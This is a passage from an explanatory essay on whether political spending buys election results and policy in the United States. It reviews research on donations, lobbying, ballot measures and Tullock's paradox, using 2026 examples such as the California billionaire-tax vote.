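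One of the rival measures, Proposition 42, bans new state taxes on financial assets. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires gave $159 million to support it, but its digital ads and mailers promoted it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. Its lead shrank from eight points just after the election to about three on 9 November, as officials counted more postal votes. *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 20 November, confirms that voters narrowly approved it and that legislators cannot override it. The healthcare union behind Proposition 40 wants to try again in 2028, and will now also have to persuade voters to undo the ban.

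The vote equation from House races gives a rough idea of whether money could have decided Proposition 40. Opponents spent 11.3 times as much as supporters, and ln(11.3) is about 2.4. The estimates by Levitt, Stratmann and Alan Gerber correspond to values of b of about 0.8, 3.1 and 5.7, so if both sides had spent the same, the yes vote would have been about 2, 7.5 or 14 points higher. The tax needed 2.8 more points to pass, so it would still have failed on Levitt's estimate but passed on the other two. Leaving out the $159 million for Proposition 42 lowers all three gains but does not change these outcomes.

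Other factors besides money also worked against the tax. Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, opposed it early, as did Planned Parenthood and the California Teachers Association (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). They argued that a one-time tax would not solve the state's budget problems, and Newsom warned that it would drive rich taxpayers away. Without these allies, the advertisements might have been much less convincing. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, gives a simpler explanation, that Californians have a long history of rejecting tax increases.

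Yet on the same day Californians voted to extend a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, and Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income over $1 million. Far less money went into the Washington contest than into the fight over the billionaire tax. But both taxes were already law, so the different results may reflect voters' reluctance to adopt new taxes rather than the difference in spending. That reluctance cannot be the whole explanation, because Colorado's voters adopted new, higher rates for people with high incomes, again with much less spending.

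### Is it easier to block a law than to pass one?

Political scientists long believed that political spending was more effective at preserving existing law than at changing it. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), Elisabeth Gerber studied campaign finance records from 168 ballot measures in eight states. She found that businesses and industry groups had little success passing new laws by ballot measure, even when they spent heavily, but were better at blocking measures they disliked. Citizen groups, which had more volunteers and less money, were more successful at passing laws.

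This may be because someone who wants a measure to pass has to convince voters that it will work, while an opponent only has to make them unsure, since unsure voters tend to vote no. Advertisements may be good at raising doubts, but winning trust for a new law may require members and allies that an industry cannot hire in a few months.

De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, argued that earlier researchers had underestimated the effect of spending in favour of ballot measures. Supporters spend most when their measure is in trouble, so heavy spending in favour tends to accompany defeat even if it wins votes. The same problem makes incumbents' spending look useless in House races. To avoid it, the three researchers studied California measures from 1976 to 2004 using influences on spending that did not depend on a measure's chances. They found that spending on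 either side had a strong effect. Early polls on some of the measures supported this finding.

Stratmann had come to a similar conclusion in 2006 by comparing how much advertising different parts of California received about the same measures. Rogers and Middleton (2015) added experimental evidence by working with an advocacy group that mailed voting advice to randomly chosen precincts in Oregon in 2008. The mailings gained votes for measures the group supported and against those it opposed.

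These later studies are more convincing on the effect of each dollar because they account for why supporters spend so much on losing measures. Defending existing law can still be cheaper overall than changing it. If unsure voters tend to oppose most measures, supporters have to spend more to win even when each dollar works equally well on both sides.

Corporate spending to pass a new law can produce very different results, as two California campaigns show. In 2010 the utility PG&E spent about $46 million on a measure that would have made it harder for local governments to set up public power companies. The measure lost with 47.5 percent of the vote, even though its opponents had less than $100,000. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on a measure that let them treat their drivers as contractors rather than employees. It passed with almost 59 percent. Many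 voters used the apps, and the companies had threatened to cut back service if the measure failed, whereas PG&E had little to offer its customers.

Proposition 42 falls partly on both sides. It was a new law that billionaires paid to pass, but it prevented a tax that did not yet exist. Its supporters could therefore appeal to the same caution that hurt Proposition 40.

### Fear and the agenda

Big spenders may not need to win elections to gain from them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that legislators who push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become targets. Bores warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter other lawmakers, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family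 feud*.

A threat can be much cheaper than a campaign, because one fund can threaten every member of Congress. Suppose a fund has $150 million, enough for ten campaigns at $15 million each, and attacks members who vote against its wishes. If five members defy it, all five will face a campaign, but if fifty do, each has a one-in-five chance of facing one. The threat is therefore strongest when every member expects the others to give in. It weakens if the targets keep winning, or if someone else will pay to defend them, as Public First did for Bores.

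The crypto industry's experience is some evidence that such threats work. After Fairshake's apparent successes in 2024, 18 Democratic senators voted in June 2025 for the GENIUS Act, which gave the industry the legal framework it wanted for stablecoins, digital tokens that companies peg to the dollar. Some may have voted for it out of fear, but others may have liked the bill, won changes to it, or listened to constituents who own crypto. White thinks much of the industry's leverage in Congress came from fear of its dominance, and that the 2026 results have weakened that leverage considerably.

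Others argue that money matters mainly by deciding what politicians talk about. The political scientist Alex Keena makes this case in Rogelberg (2026), *'He basically gets to steer a political party'*, arguing that Musk's donations give him a say over which issues Republicans take up, even after their candidates lose. Republicans who hope for his money in 2028 have a reason to listen. The argument is weaker when applied to voters. Fairshake's advertisements have rarely mentioned crypto, and in a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance.

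Keena's claim is also hard to test, since almost any donor can find some topic that politicians discussed after a donation. The claim would be more persuasive if Republicans took up a cause of Musk's that they had avoided until he donated.

Losing can also leave a donor worse off than staying out. Democrats now control both houses of Congress and can subpoena witnesses and documents without the president's signature. They have signalled that they will scrutinise a merger of SpaceX and Tesla that Musk is considering. Talarico, whom Musk spent more than $200 million trying to keep out of the Senate, will have a vote there for six years.

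## Do donations and lobbying change what governments do?

A donor who cannot decide an election may still influence the winner. Companies in particular seem to give for this reason. Weschle reports that legislators who join an important committee get more money from the companies it affects, and less after they leave. Companies and other groups also spend more than $3 billion a year on lobbyists to make their case to American officials.

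### Votes in Congress

Researchers started with roll-call votes because each member's vote is public. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) surveyed nearly 40 studies of donations from political action committees (PACs), which collect money from a company's managers or a union's members. In three out of four estimates, the donations had no statistically significant effect on votes or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

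This count is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks. If donations had no effect and the studies were otherwise sound, about one estimate in 40 would be significant in the expected direction by chance, but in the survey, one in four was. When Stratmann pooled the same studies in 2005, he rejected the hypothesis that donations have no effect.

But the surplus of positive results may also arise because many of the studies fail to account for companies' tendency to give to legislators who already agree with them. A legislator from an oil-producing district who believes in low taxes on drilling will receive oil money and vote for low taxes, but would probably vote the same way without the money.

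Ansolabehere and colleagues addressed this problem by analysing the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members from 1978 to 1994. In each two-year Congress, the Chamber picks 12 to 20 bills and scores every member from 0 to 100 for how often they voted its way. The researchers first compared different members, adjusting for party and for how each district votes, as most earlier studies had done. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a member's score by at most 2 points, and an extra $50,000 from labour PACs changed it by 6. Replacing the member with someone from the other party changed it by more than 30.

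They then compared each member's scores across years, which keeps convictions and district much the same, just as Levitt's rematches kept the candidates the same. If donations changed votes, a member's score should have risen when corporate money did. It didn't, so the 2 points in the first comparison probably reflect the kind of member who attracts corporate money. Voting scores from five other organisations, including a union federation and an environmental group, gave similar results.

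Even this comparison could miss some kinds of influence. If a company gives a member the same amount every two years and always gets the same support, the analysis shows no effect because neither changes. Averaging over a dozen or more bills also hides a changed vote on the one bill a donor cared about.

Studies of repeated votes on a single industry's business have found that members' votes changed when the industry's donations to them changed. Stratmann (2002) found this for financial regulation, and Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian (2022), in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives*, found it for sugar. In Stratmann's study, donations from competing industries partly offset each other, and junior members responded more than senior ones. Donations probably have little effect on a member's general position, which depends mostly on party and voters, but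 they can sometimes change a vote on a narrow issue that few voters follow.

### Getting a meeting

Companies can seldom persuade officials who will not meet them. Officials also have limited time, so meeting donors leaves them less time for everyone else. But donors who get more meetings than other people do not necessarily get them because of their donations, since legislators may prefer to meet their allies.

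Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), used an experiment to test whether donors get more access to congressional officials. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, who had not yet co-sponsored the bill. Each email asked for a meeting with about a dozen of the group's supporters from the member's district, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. In a random third of the emails the group called these supporters "active political donors", and in the rest "concerned constituents".

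| Who agreed to meet the visitors | Offices told they were donors | Offices told they were constituents |
|---|---|---|
| The member or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Anyone senior, including the two above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The top row represents only 8 of 64 offices in the donor group and 3 of 127 in the other group. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but its exact size is uncertain because the counts are small.

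The emails did not mention how much the visitors had given or to whom. Some offices may have hoped for a first donation, and others may have thought that a group with so many donors cared strongly about the bill. Someone who had personally made a large donation would presumably get at least as much access.

The experiment shows almost nothing about policy. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group, and Congress never voted on it.

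Donors do not get better access to officials everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). The law requires municipalities to answer such requests, whereas members of Congress can meet whomever they like, so donations may help mainly where officials have a choice.

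### What donations are worth to a company

If donations brought companies valuable favours, their shareholders should benefit. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020), in *Quid Pro Quo?*, looked for such gains in share prices, using nearly 19,000 elections and 3,000 listed companies over more than three decades. They focused on very close elections in which a company had donated to only one candidate. Luck largely decides such elections, so companies whose candidate barely won should otherwise resemble those whose candidate barely lost. Share prices moved almost identically in the two groups. A second test, based on changes in betting odds during Senate campaigns, gave nearly the same result.

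The three researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.3 percent of a company's value. For a company worth $100 billion, that limit is $300 million, while its PAC could give a candidate only about $10,000 over two years. The donation could therefore repay itself thousands of times without the test detecting it. But most companies' value evidently does not depend much on whether one legislator they supported wins.

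A company whose candidate loses can also start giving to the winner. Weschle cites a study of close elections by Fouirnaies and Hall (2014), in which the winning party's share of contributions rose by 20 to 25 percentage points at the next election. If money can buy access after the vote as well as before it, a company loses little by backing the wrong candidate, and the close-election test will understate the value of being able to donate.

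A change in the law can take away an industry's ability to donate altogether. In *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?*, Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021) studied insurers, who are among the biggest spenders in state politics, as states changed their rules on corporate donations. On most measures, they found little evidence that being able to donate brought the industry better treatment, although Weschle notes that a few outcomes did favour it.

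Other studies of legal changes find larger effects. A 2021 study by Gilens and colleagues, included in Weschle's review, found that states whose bans on corporate spending were ended by *Citizens United* ended up with lower corporate tax rates and fewer laws that favour people who sue companies. The ruling also helped Republicans win elections, and Republicans tend to favour both policies, so the money may have changed who held office without changing any official's mind.

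Wen (2026), in *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking*, studied health insurers' records from 2002 to 2022. Wen reports that in states with a history of corruption, insurers that donated more collected more in premiums from Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance programmes for people with low incomes and for older people. Wen also reports that regulators were less likely to tell these insurers to correct problems after a financial examination.

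Insurers choose where to donate, so they may have given more in states where they expected to grow. Wen therefore also compared states before and after a 2016 Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to prosecute officials for corruption. After the ruling, insurers' donations rose more in high-corruption states than elsewhere, and their premiums from the two programmes in high-corruption states rose by about $15 million relative to those in low-corruption states. States were also changing their Medicaid programmes at different times in these years, which makes the ruling's effect harder to isolate.

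Wen's results do not necessarily contradict those of Fouirnaies and Fowler. A state official can award a Medicaid contract to one insurer, while more people have to agree to a rule that helps the whole industry. An effect that is large in a few corrupt states may also be hard to see in an average over all states.

### A return of 22,000 percent

In October 2004 Congress gave multinational companies a year to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of the usual 35. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found a return of more than $220 in tax savings for every dollar companies spent lobbying for this tax holiday. Ninety-three companies spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion, according to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*. The drug company Eli Lilly alone spent $8.52 million and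 saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

A company deciding whether to lobby could not have expected anything like this return, because the researchers chose a campaign that had succeeded. At the outset, the average gain to expect from lobbying is:

expected gain = V × (p₁ − p₀)

Here V is what the law is worth to the companies, p₁ is the chance that it passes with the lobbying, and p₀ is the chance that it passes anyway. If V is the $62 billion the companies saved, and $283 million of lobbying raised the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, the expected gain was $6.2 billion, a return of about 2,100 percent. If it raised the chance by one point, the return was about 120 percent. Below roughly half a point, the lobbying cost more than its expected gain, even though the law passed. The return was 22,000 percent only if the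 law was certain to pass with the lobbying and certain to fail without it.

The $62 billion is probably too high as well. Some companies would have left their profits abroad rather than pay 35 percent, so they did not save the whole difference. A single company's return on its lobbying is even harder to work out, because the tax holiday was also open to companies that had not lobbied for it. Eli Lilly would have saved just as much if the other companies had won the tax holiday without its help.

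Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such returns are normal, because it is usually impossible to put a figure on what lobbying gains. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tried to find out by including policies that failed to become law. She identified all 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008. Most never reached the floor of either house, and 45 became law. She followed individual policies because they often move between bills. For example, a tax credit for solar energy started in an energy bill that failed, then became law as part of the bank bailout.

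Kang then modelled lobbying as a contest among coalitions representing coal, oil and gas, nuclear power and renewables. On average, their lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. A coalition without opponents would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. Where coalitions opposed each other, their efforts partly cancelled out, reducing the total effect by about a fifth.

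Yet the average return on lobbying was between 137 and 152 percent, because a policy was worth more than $500 million to the average coalition. An extra 1.2 percent chance of $500 million is worth $6 million, twice what the lobbying cost. That return is excellent, but it is about 1/150 of 22,000 percent.

Some of this return comes from an assumption in the model. Lobbying reports disclose a group's total spending but not how much it spends on each policy, so Kang assumed that groups keep spending on a policy until one more dollar would bring in only a dollar. The model therefore could not have found that companies waste money by lobbying too much. However, as she points out in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (Kang, 2015), her estimates leave out any influence on which proposals reach Congress, because the 538 she studied had all been introduced.

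### Who wins lobbying fights?

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) took a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were trying to influence the federal government, identified 214 sides on those issues, and followed the issues for four years. According to the publisher's summary, 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

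Money can be useful even if it doesn't predict the winner, because when two rich industries fight each other, one of them has to lose. Rich and poor groups also often end up on the same side, and people without a lobbyist are usually not among the 214 sides.

Studies that look only at policy changes can miss the influence of money, because the present law often reflects earlier victories by the same rich groups. Those victories tend to last, since changing a law requires agreement from many officials. Suppose an industry won a tax break in 1990 and has spent money to defend it successfully ever since. A study of policy changes between 1999 and 2002 would show no change in the industry's favour.

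A 2009 bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions passed the House but died in the Senate. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by companies that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

### Whose preferences prevail?

Researchers can also look for influence by comparing what different people want with what the government later does. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes to national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90 percent of the population, recorded the positions of the main interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four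 years.

Gilens and Page found that support from affluent people and from interest groups each predicted whether a policy change happened. Once they accounted for both, middle-income support made almost no difference. A change happened about 18 percent of the time when a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and about 45 percent of the time when four-fifths did. Many news reports concluded that the United States was an oligarchy.

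Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts this result with Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that spending does not reliably predict who wins. But the two studies measure different things. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the opposing sides in each fight, both of which may be rich. Gilens and Page added up the positions of many powerful groups, including some that did not lobby on a given proposal.

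Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. In Gilens and Page's data, the correlation between the two groups' support for proposals was 0.78, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Peter Enns argued that the groups want similar things even where one is consistently keener on proposals than the other, because they still tend to agree on which proposals are better. If so, a government that followed middle-income Americans would do much the same as one that followed the rich.

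Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, looked at the 185 proposals, about a tenth of the total, on which majorities of the rich and the middle class disagreed. The rich got their way on 53 percent of them and the middle class on 47 percent. If a coin toss had settled each one, the split would have been at least that uneven almost half the time.

This seriously challenges the view that the rich simply get what they want. But counting majorities ignores their size, so a proposal that 51 percent of the rich favour is treated like one that 90 percent favour. Gilens and Page's method uses these differences, though it has to separate the influence of two groups whose opinions are very similar. Their evidence that affluent people have some extra influence is much stronger than their evidence that everyone else has none.

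None of these studies measures the effect of political spending itself. The affluent people in the surveys had household incomes of around $146,000 in 2012 dollars, typical of comfortable professionals, and national polls include too few billionaires to study. Affluent people also vote more often than others, and most members of Congress are affluent and may share their views regardless of donations or lobbying.

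In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared public opinion with policy across many countries and found that policy is somewhat closer to what richer people want. Donations are unlikely to be the only reason, because many democracies restrict them much more than the United States does.

### Low attention and weak opposition

Natural disasters provide some of the best evidence on when donors get their way. Weschle reports that Kaplan and colleagues (2019) found no relationship between donations and congressional votes in normal times. After a disaster, when the press and public were paying less attention to Congress, legislators were more likely to vote as their donors wanted. Donors do not control when a hurricane strikes, so legislators most likely took advantage of the distraction.

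Amendments offered in committee usually get little attention. McKay (2019), in *Buying Amendments?*, compared the written requests of 866 groups with 564 amendments that senators offered in committee while writing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of Americans. She made the comparison partly with plagiarism-detection software, according to University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*. McKay's *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators* reports that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times as likely as others who lobbied the committee to have their requests introduced as amendments.

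Some of that difference may reflect friendship or shared views, since lobbyists probably prefer to raise money for senators who already agree with them. Senators can also introduce an amendment to please a lobbyist without expecting it to pass. Still, matching wording is more direct evidence of influence than a correlation between donations and votes, because it links a particular request to a particular text.

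Donations may also benefit companies after a law has passed. Weschle's review includes a 2005 study in which nuclear power companies that donated faced less monitoring, and a 2021 study in which donors to local politicians were more likely to renegotiate their government contracts. Such a donor can bid low to win a contract and get better terms later. In Lithuania, a ban on corporate donations removed donors' advantage in winning public contracts.

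A legislator's party and constituents influence most roll-call votes more than money does, but they have little influence on narrow provisions. Parties seldom take positions on the details of an amendment, and voters rarely hear about them. Officials may also know less about the subject than lobbyists do and rely on them to explain it. If a clause is worth $50 million to one company and taxpayers bear the cost, each American pays about 15 cents, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight it. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues say that business interests can be effective when nobody opposes them or when their opponents lack the resources to contest every issue.

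A very large favour can go mostly unnoticed if it is technical enough. The 2004 tax holiday was worth tens of billions of dollars, but it was one provision in a major tax bill. Companies usually gain money this way, through lower taxes, contracts or lighter inspection. Someone who wanted command of a police force or control of a ministry would find it much harder to avoid attention, because the officials who would lose their authority would have good reason to object.

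## Why is so little spent on politics if policy is worth so much?

Companies that gain millions or billions of dollars from a clause in a law seldom spend more than a small fraction of that sum to get it. This gap between what interests spend on influencing policy and what the policy is worth to them is called Tullock's paradox, after the American economist Gordon Tullock, who asked about it in *The Purchase of Politicians* (1972). Campaigns in the United States were then spending about $200 million. Ansolabehere and colleagues calculate that, at an ordinary rate of return, donors could have expected at most $250 million to $300 million back, while hundreds of billions of dollars in government spending and regulatory costs were supposedly at stake. Some accounts, including Futility Closet's *The Tullock Paradox* (2026), date the paradox to 1980, when Tullock published a mathematical model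 of spending to influence policy.

By 2000, campaigns were spending $3 billion, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion. Ansolabehere and colleagues also give figures for particular industries.

| Donors | Donations | What was at stake | Donations as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, 2000 | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | 0.01% |
| Crop producers and processors, 2000 | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | 0.015% |
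| Dairy producers, 2000 | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports | 0.13% |
| Oil and gas companies, 2000 | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies | 2% |
| Sugar producers, 1985 | $192,000 | More than $5 billion over five years | 0.004% |

Some of these shares are too low. A defence contractor has to build the aircraft it sells, so a contract is worth much less to the contractor than the contract's price. If contractors kept 10 percent as profit, they had $13.4 billion at stake, and their donations equalled 0.1 percent of that.

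The sugar figure comes from Stratmann's study of a 1985 House vote on the subsidy. He estimated that $3,000 from the industry's PACs made a member's support almost certain, and that without such money the industry would have lost 203 to 210 instead of winning 267 to 146. The difference is 64 votes, which at $3,000 each comes to exactly $192,000, so the figure seems to count only the votes that switched and not everything the industry gave. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) uses a fuller count. Sugar PACs gave $2.8 million in the two years up to the 1998 elections, while import barriers and subsidies earned the industry more than $1 billion a year. Annual contributions were still only about 0.14 percent of annual gains.

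Legal limits did not keep the donations low. Only 4 percent of PAC donations to congressional candidates in 2000 were at or near the $10,000 maximum, and the average was $1,700. If PACs had given the maximum to every candidate they supported, they would have given six times as much. Two in five of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC.

### How much should they spend?

The usual benchmark comes from the model in Tullock's *Efficient Rent-Seeking* (1980). A rent is a gain that comes from a government privilege, such as a subsidy or a protected market. Tullock treated the fight over a rent as a kind of lottery, in which spending more improves a player's chances without guaranteeing a win. If player i spends x_i, that player's chance of winning is

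p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

where n is the number of players and r measures how strongly the outcome depends on spending. When r is 1, each dollar works like one lottery ticket. When r is 0, everyone has the same chance whatever they spend.

Suppose the prize is worth V to every player. One more dollar from player i raises that player's chance by r × p_i × (1 − p_i) / x_i. It is worth spending as long as that increase, multiplied by V, comes to more than a dollar. If all n players are alike, each has a 1/n chance, and they stop when each has spent r(n − 1)V/n². Together they spend

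r(n − 1)/n × V

With two players and r = 1, each spends a quarter of the prize, and half of it is gone before anyone wins. With ten players, 90 percent is gone. (The formula fails if r is so high that players would lose money on average and do better to stay out.)

Two contractors competing for $13.4 billion in profit should therefore spend $6.7 billion between them, about 500 times what the whole defence industry donated. The formula matches the donations only if r is about 0.002. Money would then have almost no effect, since outspending an equal rival by ten to one would raise a player's chance of winning from 50 percent to 50.1 percent.

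But total spending also falls towards zero when a player has hardly any opposition. Let r be 1 again, and suppose the prize is worth V₁ to one player and V₂ to the other. They spend V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂) in total, and the first player wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂). The sugar programme cost consumers about $1.1 billion a year around 1990, or a little over $4 per American, which is too little for most people to organise over. Suppose the sugar industry has $1 billion at stake and its only opponent behaves as though it had $1 million at stake. The industry spends just under $1 million, the opponent spends about $1,000, and the industry wins 99.9 percent of the time. Total spending is only 0.1 percent of the industry's prize, even though each dollar is as effective as in the earlier contest, where the players spent half the prize.

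Low spending relative to the stakes therefore cannot show by itself whether money buys little influence or opponents are weak. Telling these explanations apart requires other evidence, such as who gives money, to whom, and when. The sugar industry's real opponents are stronger than the one in this example, because manufacturers of sweets and soft drinks also pay the higher sugar price and employ lobbyists.

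### Giving for its own sake

Ansolabehere and colleagues think that most political giving is consumption. People donate to candidates much as they donate to charities or public radio, because they care about the cause, enjoy taking part or have a friend who asked them. If so, donations should rise with donors' incomes and depend little on the value of government favours.

To test this, they analysed spending on elections for governor from 1976 to 2000. When a state's income per person rose by 1 percent, campaign spending per person rose by about 1.2 percent. State government spending made no detectable difference, but it tended to rise with income, which makes their effects hard to separate. Within the margin of error, a 1 percent rise in government spending might have increased campaign spending by as much as half a percent.

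Their study of 94 top executives at 12 large companies is easier to interpret. These executives had more to gain from policy than almost anyone, and each could legally give $25,000 a year. Over two years they gave an average of $7,500, about 0.05 percent of their pay. That is close to the 0.04 percent of national income that Americans as a whole spent on campaigns in 2000.

If people donate for pleasure, as a form of consumption, that can explain why 21 million people gave an average of about $115 each in 2000. It is less obvious why their motives should deter investors, who give to get favorable policy. If $200,000 can bring an industry $1 billion, the industry should spend it even if other people give for pleasure. Ansolabehere and colleagues reply that small donors weaken the investors' bargaining position, since a politician who can raise money from the public has little need to please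 a PAC.

They found some support for this in how candidates raised extra money when a race required it. PACs supplied 46 percent of the funds in safe House seats but only 31 percent in the closest races, where small donations made up most of the difference. In the 1990s, a Senate race cost about $24 million in California and $2 million in a small state, but California's candidates received only about $1 million more from PACs.

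Older elections fit the consumption account less well. Relative to national income, presidential campaigns of the 1880s and 1890s spent about three times as much as typical campaigns since. Spending collapsed in the first decade of the twentieth century, after reforms that included the secret ballot and a civil service less open to patronage. It probably fell because money could no longer buy as many votes and government jobs, not because Americans suddenly lost their taste for politics. If so, at least part of the earlier spending was an investment.

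### From 21 million donors to 100

OpenSecrets projects that candidates, parties and outside groups will have spent $11.9 billion on the 2026 federal elections once all reports are in (Hamrick 2026, *What Nearly $12 Billion Couldn't Buy*). The table compares this with spending on the 2000 elections and the 2002 midterms. The figures for the economy and federal outlays are rounded official numbers, with estimates for 2026.

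| Election | Federal election spending | GDP | Share of GDP | Federal outlays that year | Share of outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (presidential) | $3 billion | $10.3 trillion | 0.03% | $1.8 trillion | 0.17% |
| 2002 (midterm) | $2.2 billion | $10.9 trillion | 0.02% | $2 trillion | 0.11% |
| 2026 (midterm) | $11.9 billion | $32 trillion | 0.04% | $7.4 trillion | 0.16% |

Tullock's paradox still holds despite record election spending. Two years of campaigning cost less than 0.2% of what the federal government spends in one year. Ansolabehere and colleagues reported that contributions had not risen appreciably as a share of GDP in more than a century, but election spending as a share of GDP almost doubled between the 2002 and 2026 midterms.

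The sources of political spending have changed more. In 2000 PACs spent only about $20 million on independent expenditures. By 13 November 2026, outside groups had reported $4 billion in independent spending on House and Senate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Outside money, race by race* (2026), an unofficial tracker of federal filings. That is more than the $3.56 billion the candidates themselves had raised, according to USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* (2026). Cameron reports that one percent of donors gave 98 percent of the donations to outside groups. Musk's $445 million alone equals donations of $115 each from about two million people, after adjusting for inflation.

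The extra money in an expensive race no longer comes mainly from small donors. The Texas Senate race cost roughly $680 million, a record for a non-presidential election, and Musk supplied about a third of it. Donations within the legal limit still let the winner, James Talarico, compete without relying on a billionaire. But his opponent depended heavily on Musk, and Ansolabehere and colleagues thought small donors prevented that kind of dependence.

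Large donors may also give for personal satisfaction rather than financial return. Musk may simply have wanted his side to win, although at a conference on 18 November he said he felt "pretty foolish" about how much he had spent. If his fortune earns 4 percent a year, he gave about 0.6 percent of that income over the two years, twelve times the share of their pay that the executives gave. Someone who enjoys politics more than most executives do might well spend that much.

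The idea that donors give for pleasure is harder to apply to companies. Corporations spent $517 million on federal elections in the 15 months to March 2026, compared with $461 million in the two years before the 2024 elections, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen in Xinhua's *How big money is shaping 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026). Cryptocurrency, AI and online betting companies were prominent among the donors, as legislators were taking more interest in all three industries. Companies that start giving when regulation approaches are behaving like investors. The consumption account still describes most individual donors, and perhaps some billionaires, but it no longer explains most of the money that outside groups spend.

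### Money that buys little

A simpler explanation is that donors give little because donations have little influence on policy. The studies of roll-call votes suggest that a member's votes usually depend much more on party and constituents than on donations. On this view, the companies without PACs are right that donating would gain them little, and donations would stay small even where the stakes are enormous.

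This explanation is harder to accept when the stakes are very large. The sugar industry's $2.8 million would have paid for itself by raising the chance of keeping a programme worth $2 billion over two years by just 0.14 percentage points. Even an industry that thinks donations barely work has reason to keep giving until another dollar would return less than a dollar. Small donations therefore imply only that additional money would have achieved little, and the money already given may have achieved more.

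### Legislators who undercut one another

Legislators may also sell their votes for less than the votes are worth to the buyer. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how a buyer could get a majority for almost nothing by making payments depend on whether a vote decided the result.

Suppose a legislature has 101 members, each of whom would lose $1 million if a certain bill passed. A lobbyist offers every member $1.1 million for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive and $10 for a yes vote that does not. Each member does better by voting yes whatever the others do, because a decisive vote earns more than the member would lose from the bill, and any other yes vote earns $10 without changing the outcome. All 101 vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the lobbyist pays each member only $10, or $1,010 in total, to pass a bill that costs the members $101 million.

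The trick works only if members lose nothing by voting yes when their vote doesn't change the outcome. Voters may punish a representative for voting yes even if the bill would have passed anyway. If replacing the lost support takes $50,000 in advertising, the lobbyist has to offer each member at least that much, and the price of the whole chamber rises to about $5 million. A rival lobbyist could also make the same offer for voting no. Ansolabehere and colleagues object to models with a single donor because bargains this good should attract other donors.

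If pivotal bribes explain Tullock's paradox, favours bought cheaply should pass by large majorities and have only one buyer. The 1985 sugar vote partly fits this prediction. The industry would have won with only four of the 64 votes that switched, and the other 60 made it unlikely that any member's vote would be decisive. But members apparently received more than token sums, and bills often pass by large margins without any bribery.

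### Threats that cost nothing

A donor can also influence a candidate with money that it never spends. Chamon and Kaplan observe that a candidate's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' spending, so an extra dollar for the opponent hurts the candidate as much as an extra dollar of their own helps.

In their example, an interest group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 in return for support, and threatens to give the opponent $10,000 if the candidate refuses. The candidate ends up either $2,000 ahead or $10,000 behind, so the group gets as much support as an ordinary $12,000 donation would have bought. The weaker candidate also has a reason to cooperate, because the group could raise its donation to the stronger candidate from $2,000 to $10,000, a threat worth $8,000. Public records show the $2,000 donation but not the threats.

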